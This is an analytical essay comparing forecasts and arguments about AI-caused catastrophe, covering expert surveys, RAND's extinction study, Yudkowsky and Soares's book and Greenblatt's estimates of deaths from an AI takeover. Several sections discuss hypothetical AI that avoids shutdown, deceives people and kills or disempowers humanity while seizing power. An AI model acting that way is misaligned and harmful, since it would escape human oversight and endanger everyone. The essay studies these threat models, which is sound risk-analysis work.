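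The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. They did this well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of their disagreement.

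Rosenberg and colleagues mainly asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted only extinction or a collapse of at least a million years in which either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was below $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes permanent AI rule over billions of living people.

The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even this slight convergence owed little to the debate. The sceptics' mean actually fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, for different reasons:

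- Three pointed to the way governments and the public were responding to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because an agreement to slow AI research now seemed more likely.
- One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.
- One moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover.
- One gave no reason.

The participant who moved probability to takeover may have been no less worried. Their estimate fell because the definition excluded takeovers that left enough people alive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project also found the focus on extinction confusing. This reader otherwise agreed with the concerned group but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

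Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, a 32-fold difference. For existential catastrophe, the concerned group's estimate was 167 times the sceptics'. The sceptics therefore thought that many of the worst AI disasters would leave enough people to recover. But the groups were still far apart on mass death, which counts whether or not the survivors could recover, so they disagreed about much more than whether a few remote communities would escape.

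### What might change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which in this project were questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. A good crux has to be reasonably likely to go either way and has to make a difference when it does. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person whose estimate is 25%. There is a 20% chance that some event happens, in which case the estimate falls to 6.2%. Otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%:

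0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

It has to be, because a person who expects the evidence to lower their estimate on average should lower it now.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar testing group would find before 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, so most of their disagreement would last until well after 2030.

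The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 may not meet the exact terms of the METR question, but they are close to what the sceptics had in mind, so it would be worth asking the same eleven people again.

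These differences reflected two general views of the world. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both views describe the past accurately, but the two groups couldn't settle in eight weeks of debate which is the better guide to advanced AI.

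### What the sceptics expected over a thousand years

Both the sceptics and the concerned group expected AI to become highly capable. The sceptics' median probability that AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI will displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

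The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Severe outcomes included extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, and people's average well-being falling below 4 out of 10. A sceptic's estimate of AI risk could be 0.12% or 30%, depending on the question.

Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as substantial evidence that the two sides agree more about the long run. That is probably right, but the question extended the time span and widened the range of outcomes at once, so it is unclear which change brought the answers together. The sceptics may have been thinking mainly of miserable lives rather than deaths. They also didn't find their shorter-term estimates reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity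 dying in exactly the same way as to a 25% chance.

### The expert panel's risk forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an ongoing panel of 339 experts, whereas the tournament and the collaboration were single projects. The institute also puts its questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

In its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, using the tournament's threshold for one. Experts answered under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

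| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to act.

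The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Some who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every kind of danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers outside AI were still substantial on their own. Experts may therefore disagree about how to classify a nuclear war or pandemic in which AI plays some part, even when they agree on how likely it is.

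A second question in the survey had a far lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. The death threshold is close to the one in the American state laws, but the damage threshold is a hundred times as high. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

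Experts gave even odds that the event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Multiplying this by the 62% chance of the event gives about a 31% chance by that year. A headline writer could describe either the 62% or the 2% in the table as the experts' estimate of an AI disaster, but the two thresholds differ by about 800 million deaths.

The 2026 forecasts for catastrophe by 2100, even those that assume rapid progress, are lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the tournament's figure came from 30 people and didn't assume a particular scenario, while the panel is larger and made up mostly of different people. The institute's published highlights from the ninth survey give no separate figure for extinction, so we can't tell from them whether experts now expect more or fewer survivors.

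### A vote share reported as a probability

Combining the 2% and 10% estimates into one requires knowing how likely each scenario is. The panel's first report, in November 2025, seemed to provide these probabilities. It gave the average expert's view as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, which would leave 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, these probabilities imply an overall risk of catastrophe of about 4% to 8% by 2100.

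But the 23% and 28% were forecasts of the panel's vote, not probabilities. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate has an 80% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert's forecast of the panel's vote doesn't reveal how likely they think rapid progress is.

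Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her average forecast of the vote is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If she gives the single most likely result instead, she will answer 20%. titotal, a blogger who discussed the problem with the institute, showed that the best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. Many respondents probably didn't notice any of this, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question about the chance of rapid progress, so the published average mixes answers to different questions.

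The institute corrected the wording in its report by early December 2025. It had a sensible reason for asking about a vote. People in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued, fairly, that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal suggested asking for the plain probability first, then adding questions about the vote that the organisers can score.

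Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. Panellists who disagree that much about what AI can already do may imagine very different worlds from the same description when they estimate the risk under slow progress.

### The same people nine months later

In the panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question for the first time, nine months after originally asking it. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts'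 average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

New respondents can't have caused this rise. Of everyone who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. A larger effect isn't necessarily a more harmful one, and 57.5% of experts in the same survey expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

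The experts may still have been underestimating the pace of AI. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

The institute said its tenth survey would be about the benefits of AI, and it doesn't seem to have published a repeat of the risk questions by early December 2026. When it does, the two scenarios should make any change easier to interpret. Experts will need to raise their 10% estimate if they have come to see advanced AI as more dangerous, but not if they have only become surer that progress will be rapid.

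## Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' separate forecasts for catastrophe and extinction implied that about one in four AI catastrophes would kill nearly everyone. People might survive the others because AI is unable to reach them all, or because AI that could kill them all has some reason to let them live. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, has studied whether AI could kill everyone. The debate about motive is mostly between people who already expect AI to become powerful enough to do so, but disagree about whether it would.

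### What RAND found

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. RAND published their report in May 2025, and Vermeer described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it. They didn't count a disaster as extinction if anyone survived, even if society collapsed.

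They examined three dangers that people often call existential. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* quotes the report's conclusion on each:

- Nuclear war: the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors.
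- Pandemics: the team couldn't determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.
- Deliberate overheating of the planet: the team called this a "true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, but thought it unclear what AI would contribute.

The finding on nuclear war agrees with the superforecasters' estimates, which implied that only about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction. With pandemics, the difficulty is killing the last few survivors. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks the species could eventually recover from a few thousand. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves, after the society that supplied its electricity had collapsed.

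The team concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without them. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build AI that has all four, perhaps unintentionally. He concluded that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone, but gave no probability.

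One speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, is more confident than RAND that people would survive. They expect AI to become superintelligent before it can maintain and reproduce itself without human infrastructure. In their view, an AI that brought down civilisation would therefore stop working too, and some people would outlive it. This is a good reason to expect a clumsy AI system to fail, but a clever one could realise that it still needs people to run its power stations, so it could wait until robots can do the work.

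RAND's study has two main weaknesses. The team could assess only methods that people already know about, and a far more intelligent system might find others. Vermeer's point about scattered survivors still applies, because any method would have to reach them. The team also treated the three dangers mostly one at a time. They acknowledge that a capable attacker might combine several, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

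### After AI has taken over

RAND imagined AI attacking a world that people still run. AI that had already seized effectively all power would meet most of RAND's four requirements. It would control the physical systems and no longer need to deceive anybody, and it probably couldn't have kept its power for long if it still depended on unwilling human workers. It would also have as much time as it needed. The only requirement in doubt would be the aim of causing extinction.

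RAND's report says extinction would not be plausible in its three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". But, as Tegmark pointed out in Toronto, people have driven species extinct as a by-product. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic AI risk requires neither hostility nor intent to harm humanity. They count irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as catastrophic, and these are easier to cause by accident than extinction, so their argument doesn't necessarily contradict RAND's. People who think AI would kill everyone after taking over do contradict RAND, because they mostly expect extinction to be a side effect.

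### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published this book in September 2025, six months before Soares presented it at Harvard. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes its thesis, which is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. The book, its online supplement and related writings by the two men and their institute give the following argument:

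1. Superintelligence will pursue goals. Companies are trying to build AI that does, because it is useful. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that solving problems over long periods is essentially the same thing as pursuing goals.
2. Developers can't choose those goals precisely, because they grow AI through training and don't design it part by part. Soares draws an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who use contraception.
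3. Most goals that AI might end up with leave no room for people. *The problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, argues that most states of the world a superintelligence could aim for would be "incompatible with human life".
4. People would not be useful to it. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a human and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone.
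5. People would be in its way. They use land, energy and materials that it could put to other uses, and they might build a rival superintelligence.
6. People would lose the conflict. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares consider loss of control the "easy call" in an otherwise unpredictable future.

Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, he also gave a reason an AI might kill people deliberately. It sounded much easier to him for an AI to take people apart for materials than to watch them all closely enough to stop them from building a competitor.

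*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* argues that people would be useless to AI even for goals that seem to need them, such as learning the truth about the world. If AI valued exactly the kinds of truths that people tend to express, it could produce more of them by other means than keeping people around to talk. If it did want living people for this purpose, those alive today would not be the most productive or need the least food, so AI would need to value people for their own sake to keep them alive.

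MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively soon. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky had already announced in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

The argument's weakest step is from most possible goals to most likely goals. The number of conceivable goals that would kill us doesn't show which goals training on human writing tends to produce. One reader of a later online discussion made this point and added that developers are deliberately trying to imitate human minds. Another answered that developers shape only outward behaviour, using a process they don't fully understand, and hope this produces the right kind of mind. Both descriptions are accurate, so it is uncertain how much human concern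 training would leave in an AI system that takes over. A small amount might be enough to save people, which is the main objection to the book's title.

### Three ways people might die

Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, developed this objection in the group's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He leaves out cases in which AI gains power through deals with people and largely honors those deals. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone would die if AI that had taken over had no reason to keep people alive but, unlike them, thinks it probably would have a reason. He finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

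An AI might kill people during a takeover to make it more likely to succeed or to make power easier to keep. Earlier failed attempts could also kill many people. The number of deaths would depend partly on how powerful the AI was, because a weaker AI would be more vulnerable to human resistance and so have more reason to kill.

After a takeover, AI-run industry could also kill people by growing until it boiled the oceans or consumed the living world for energy and materials. Another speaker in *Why They Disagree* argues that Earth has too little energy and material for runaway growth, and that a system which destroys its surroundings destroys itself. That may be true of machines that depend on a healthy planet, but people can survive only in a much narrower range of temperatures than machines can, so industry could kill them long before it ran out of resources.

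Finally, AI might want to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing. Training data is full of material about humans, so AI could acquire strange preferences about them in particular. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than what happens to the people now alive.

### What it would cost to keep people alive

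Saving people from industrial expansion would take AI very little effort. Greenblatt suggests AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then carry on. He estimates that this would take less than a year and probably less than a month.

The universe is expanding and galaxies keep moving out of reach, so an AI that starts to spread through space later will get fewer of them. But a month's delay would reduce what it could eventually obtain by well under a billionth. Leaving Earth habitable and building elsewhere would take longer, probably less than a year and very likely less than three, but he still estimates the loss at around a billionth or less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as uploading, might reduce the total by only about a trillionth.

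An AI with even a faint wish to keep people alive might therefore do so, if it was willing to use that share of its resources. The wish could come from preferences left over from training. It could also come from trade, if somebody else offered it something in return for human survival. Greenblatt mentions trade with aliens that the AI might meet later, and acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation in which parties who never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. When a reader asked how much of his optimism depended on trade, he guessed 60%.

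Nobody can test whether such trading partners exist. Greenblatt's case would be much easier to accept if it relied only on preferences that AIs acquire in training, which researchers can partly study in existing models.

### When slight concern would fail

Greenblatt lists several circumstances in which AI might care slightly about people and still let them die. It might be impatient and strongly want to avoid a month's delay. He notes that impatient AI would have less to gain from a slow takeover and would be more willing to accept a deal from people. Several AI systems might be competing in an industrial race and fail to coordinate, so any system that stopped to build shelters for people could fall far behind.

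An AI that wanted to keep humans alive might also never get round to it. People and organisations are bad at doing small, easy tasks unrelated to their main work, even when they want them done. A superintelligence running a vast industrial project might be better at this, but Greenblatt doesn't assume it would be perfectly rational.

Only strong concern for people would do much to protect them during the takeover, when sparing them might put the plan at risk, or if AI actively wanted them dead. Slight concern also might not preserve the world people know, since AI could destroy nearly all other life while keeping people in shelters.

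### Greenblatt's arithmetic

Greenblatt's guess is that there is an 85% chance AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough:

0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 70%

He then gives a 30% chance that AI has a large motive, meaning that it would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive. That would overcome most of the problems in the previous section, so he lowers the 20% to 15%:

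0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

AI might also not want to expand quickly, which raises the figure slightly, to about 75%. In the other 25% of cases, industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, and these include the 15% of all cases in which it kills everyone. He estimates that expansion kills about 30% of people on average, with 15 percentage points from extinction, 7 from cases in which a large share but not everyone dies, and about 7 from cases in which a smaller share dies.

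| Cause, given a takeover | Chance that a large share die | Chance of extinction | Average share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | not given | 5% | about 25% |
| An active wish to kill | 8% | 4% | not given |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 23% if the causes are independent and can overlap, and Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that 35% of people die on average. He doesn't show how he got the 35%, but it fits his other figures. Those figures imply that, in cases without extinction, expansion kills about 16% of people, the takeover about 21% and an active wish to kill perhaps 3%. If these act independently, they kill about 36% of people in total.

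The final calculation is:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

Greenblatt's estimates imply that about half of the people alive at the time of a takeover would die in expectation. This is an average over very different futures, so four billion deaths isn't necessarily his most likely outcome. The average is close to Christiano's 2023 figures, in which most people die in half of all takeovers.

Greenblatt called these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and was sorry that the forum's editors featured them for lack of a better post on the subject. One reader doubted that anybody knows enough to put numbers on it. The arithmetic is still useful because readers can replace a guess they disagree with and see how much the answer changes.

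### What counts as death

Greenblatt's definition of death is wider than the ordinary one. It includes changing people without their informed consent, if they would consider the change as bad as death or if it turns them into extremely different people. If AI rewired everyone's brains so that they adored it, he would count them all as dead. He counts uploading as death only if the person did not consent and would still object after thinking about it.

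Greenblatt's definition of extinction is stricter than the tournament's, which allowed for a few thousand survivors. He counts an outcome as extinction only if every human in the universe is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Humans whom AI creates later don't count as survivors if they don't descend from today's humans. He does not count it as extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to become something very unlike humans.

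Everyone alive at the takeover might die naturally within the 300-year window, so extinction in his sense depends on whether they leave living descendants, unless some of them live for centuries. An AI that harmed nobody but prevented all births would probably cause extinction by this definition, though many of the people he counted as killed would have died of old age.

These choices make his figures hard to compare with RAND's or the tournament's. He counts a world of eight billion people with forcibly rewritten minds as an extinction, while most observers would presumably consider those people alive. He did say that how he counted people uploaded without their consent made little difference to his numbers.

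Some readers thought it should matter more. One expected AI to prefer stored copies of people, which take fewer resources to keep and are easier to trade than living people. Greenblatt replied that keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources, and that AI with any wish to respect their preferences would probably do it. Another reader suspected that many people, including religious believers who hope for an afterlife, would rather die than be uploaded and traded to aliens. Greenblatt's definition handles that case better than a simple count of working minds would, because it depends on what the person would want.

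### Would AI care even slightly?

The first reader to comment on Redwood Research's site accepted the structure of the argument but gave at most a 10 to 15% chance that AI would care even a little. The reader assigned 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of reality who had solved the alignment problem, and 5 to 10% to aliens being involved in some way. The reader argued that developers would have to get a great deal right to make AI care about real people, and that if they had, there would probably have been no takeover. Any concern for humans that did survive training would nearly always take a degenerate form, in the reader's view, such as AI that simulates crude humans who praise it all day.

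This disagreement has a large effect on the result. If Greenblatt's 85% is replaced with 15%, the chance that AI has a slight motive and that the motive is enough falls to 0.15 × 0.80, or 12%. Industrial expansion would then probably kill everyone in more than 80% of takeovers, even allowing for AI that doesn't want to expand quickly. Two people who agree on the cost of shelters and everything else in the calculation can therefore still be as far apart as Greenblatt and the book.

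Other readers questioned whether slight concern for people would lead AI to give up even a small share of its resources for them, as Greenblatt's argument requires. Suppose that saving Earth meant giving up one galaxy. That may be only a billionth of what AI could reach, but it still contains a hundred billion stars. A person who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. In the same way, AI could mildly prefer a world with people in it and still always choose an extra galaxy over them.

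Greenblatt answered that he means a willingness to give up a small fixed share of one's resources, however large that share is in absolute terms. He thinks that even fairly committed utilitarians wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. People often show this kind of concern, but humans are the only known example. His critics think a highly capable AI system would be less likely to ignore the size of what it was giving up.

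In the longer discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt separated the two motives. He gave a 35% chance that AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to spend at least a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide the incentive, if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent and those conditions held, the chance of at least one motive would be about 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agreed with a reader that they aren't independent, since anyone who decides that kindness is rare should expect less of it from both AI and aliens.

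He had become somewhat more pessimistic by then. He raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25% to perhaps 35%, and the chance of something like extinction, apparently from this cause, from 15% to perhaps 25%. He published no new total, but putting these figures into his original calculation gives a chance of extinction of about a third and average deaths of 55% to 60% of humanity. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what counts as extinction, so part of it may be a change of definition.

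### The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that AI would care slightly about people. They suspect that picking up a little of every preference one meets is peculiar to humans, and doubt that AI would do this in training. Even if it did, they argue, its other preferences would distort any concern for people. Just as humans who love nature might still use advanced technology to remove the parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change it in some ways.

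They also think "free people getting what they want" can be interpreted in many ways. An AI might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as nearly equal to people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They give these as examples of the many ways to care about people badly, and expect reality to be stranger.

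The illustrations make a stronger case that the future would be bad than that everyone would die. In several of them, billions of people could be alive, though confined, manipulated or miserable. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that kept humanity would have no reason to look after people badly within the resources it set aside. That seems too optimistic, because an AI could very competently carry out a distorted idea of what people need. But the argument shows that survival and good treatment are separate questions, a distinction missing from the book's title.

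Soares also replied to Greenblatt on X. He was glad they agreed on the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave people as zoo animals at best. He expected an AI's weak preferences about humans to become distorted, and was sceptical that AI would keep copies of people to sell to aliens. He thought such outcomes were too exotic and "death-flavored" to be worth a caveat when explaining the basic danger, though he was happy to acknowledge the caveat and that some people think them likely.

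Soares's answer narrows the disagreement, because he uses "everyone dies" partly as shorthand for everyone dying or ending up in a condition he thinks is hardly better. The title, read literally, forecasts extinction, which is a more precise claim than Soares seems to be defending here, although MIRI does use the word "extinction" when giving its figure of more than 90%.

### Would killing people help AI take over?

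Another dispute is about deaths during the takeover itself, and arguments about trade or an AI's slight concern for humans barely affect it. Several readers thought most of the deaths would happen at this stage. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to guard against sabotage, missiles or a competing AI system, and killing its opponents would make the rest of its plan more predictable.

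Greenblatt compared a takeover with human coups, which usually kill few people. Readers objected that coup leaders need people to rule over, whereas AI wouldn't. He replied that rulers of countries rich in minerals don't need many citizens either, and coups there are still not massacres. One reader then pointed out that such rulers have to sell the minerals to foreigners, who may impose sanctions on a murderous regime. AI that controlled the whole world would have no foreign customers. I think the readers' argument is stronger, but only for the period when AI no longer needs human help.

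Before that, mass killing could backfire by provoking resistance that the AI might avoid by waiting. Greenblatt gives the example of *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast in which AI gains power gradually. In that story, killing many people early would only have provoked a stronger response, and killing them at the end barely affected the AI's chances. An AI that can wait therefore has less reason to kill than one racing against a rival, which might accept a bloodier plan that works sooner. If there are many rogue systems, at least one is also more likely to benefit from mass deaths.

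### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, responded to Greenblatt in 2026 with a different distribution of outcomes. He expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone:

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of humanity kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people killed | 8% |
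| Fewer than 1% killed | 63% |

Levin calculates from this that about 89% of people would die on average if AI takes over. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure is what one gets by treating every case in the first two rows as a takeover, assuming that half of humanity dies on average in the second row, and leaving out the third row:

(29 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

If that is how he did it, he assumes that hardly any takeovers leave nearly everyone alive. If 10 of the 63 points in the last row were instead bloodless takeovers, in which AI permanently rules a living population, the average would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or about 70%, even though he would expect AI to kill the same number of people. The difference between 89% and Greenblatt's 50% therefore depends partly on how many bloodless takeovers each of them includes.

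Levin gives several reasons for expecting so few outcomes in between. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so AI would either lose early or exterminate them to remove the threat. Human defences such as hospitals, power grids and armies tend to limit damage until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He also thinks only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead AI to kill about half of humanity. He compares this with fatal airliner accidents, of which roughly half kill everyone on board and only a small minority kill an intermediate share.

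The comparison with airliners is weak because passengers all suffer the same impact, while humanity is spread over a planet. RAND's optimism rests on that difference. Wars and pandemics, which are closer to the disasters in question, have usually killed some people and spared others. Greenblatt also allows for a middle outcome in nuclear war, since he thinks a large exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

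Levin's point about resistance is stronger. Greenblatt's middle cases require an AI that cares too little to prevent billions of deaths but enough to protect the survivors, even if the survivors are still trying to defeat it. This could happen, for instance, if the deaths occur in a war before the AI wins and the survivors can do nothing afterwards. Such cases seem less common than Greenblatt's 35% average might suggest, though that average could also come from a few near-total disasters among many mild ones.

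Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its choices by how many galaxies it stood to lose. He argues that when today's models defy people, they have usually slipped into a confused or consciously malicious persona, and that more capable systems may fail in similar ways. Greenblatt allows for irrational AI when he estimates how often an AI's slight concern for people would fail to save them, but he treats irrationality mostly as a matter of neglect. If malice is a common failure, his 4% estimate for extinction caused by an AI that actively wants to kill people is probably too low.

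### Why the answer changes few decisions

Greenblatt doesn't think people should act very differently depending on whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% or 90% of people on average, or to cause extinction in 10% or 90% of cases. In all of these cases, humanity permanently loses control of its future, and he expects that future to be much worse than it could have been. Levin agrees that most people's decisions shouldn't depend on how deadly a takeover would be. Anyone who shares Greenblatt's view of the future should mainly try to prevent a takeover.

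This is right for people who share Bostrom's long-term view. For those who care mainly about people alive now, 90% means 3.6 times as many deaths as 25%, which could change how much they would give up to prevent a takeover or which other dangers they would prioritize. Greenblatt notes that measures that don't ultimately prevent a takeover might still reduce deaths from earlier failed attempts. Saving those lives matters more to someone who expects most people to survive the final takeover than to someone who expects it to kill everyone.

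## How expected deaths are calculated

Greenblatt estimated that an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity on average. But a takeover may never happen, and AI could also kill people in other ways. An estimate of how many lives advanced AI may cost therefore needs the probability of each possible outcome as well as the share of people who would die in it:

expected deaths = N × (p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + p₃ × s₃ + …)

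N is the number of people alive, p is the probability of an outcome, and s is the share of people who die in it. The outcomes must not overlap, and their probabilities, including the probability that nobody dies, must add up to 100%.

### Two worked examples

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. Since that means the death of at least a tenth of the 8.2 billion people alive, the calculation is:

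8.2 billion × 10% × 10% = 82 million

The figure of 82 million expected deaths is a minimum for anyone who accepts the 10% probability, since a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity and smaller disasters would add to the total. If every catastrophe killed everyone, expected deaths would be 820 million. The 82 million is an average, not a prediction that 82 million people will die. There is a 90% chance of no catastrophe and a 10% chance of one that kills at least 820 million people.

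Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote in an online discussion in 2026 that he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow:

8.2 billion × 35% × 50% ≈ 1.4 billion

Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover accounts for half of this total (8.2 billion × 35% × 25% ≈ 720 million). The other half comes from takeovers that some people survive.

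The 1.4 billion expected deaths could occur over more than ten years, because only the takeover has to happen within that time. Greenblatt counts an extinction if it is complete within 300 years of the takeover, and Redwood Research's published notes give no time span for the 50%. The total excludes deaths from AI-assisted wars and pandemics in which no AI takes over.

Expected deaths depend as much on the share of people killed as on the probability of a takeover. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects a takeover to kill 89% of people on average. Combined with Shlegeris's 35% probability, that figure would imply about 2.6 billion expected deaths.

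### Why rare outcomes dominate

Suppose someone gives these probabilities for AI disasters this century:

| Outcome | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident kills 50 people | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| An attack kills a million | 10% | 1 million | 100,000 |
| A tenth of humanity dies | 2% | 820 million | 16.4 million |
| Everyone dies | 0.5% | 8.2 billion | 41 million |

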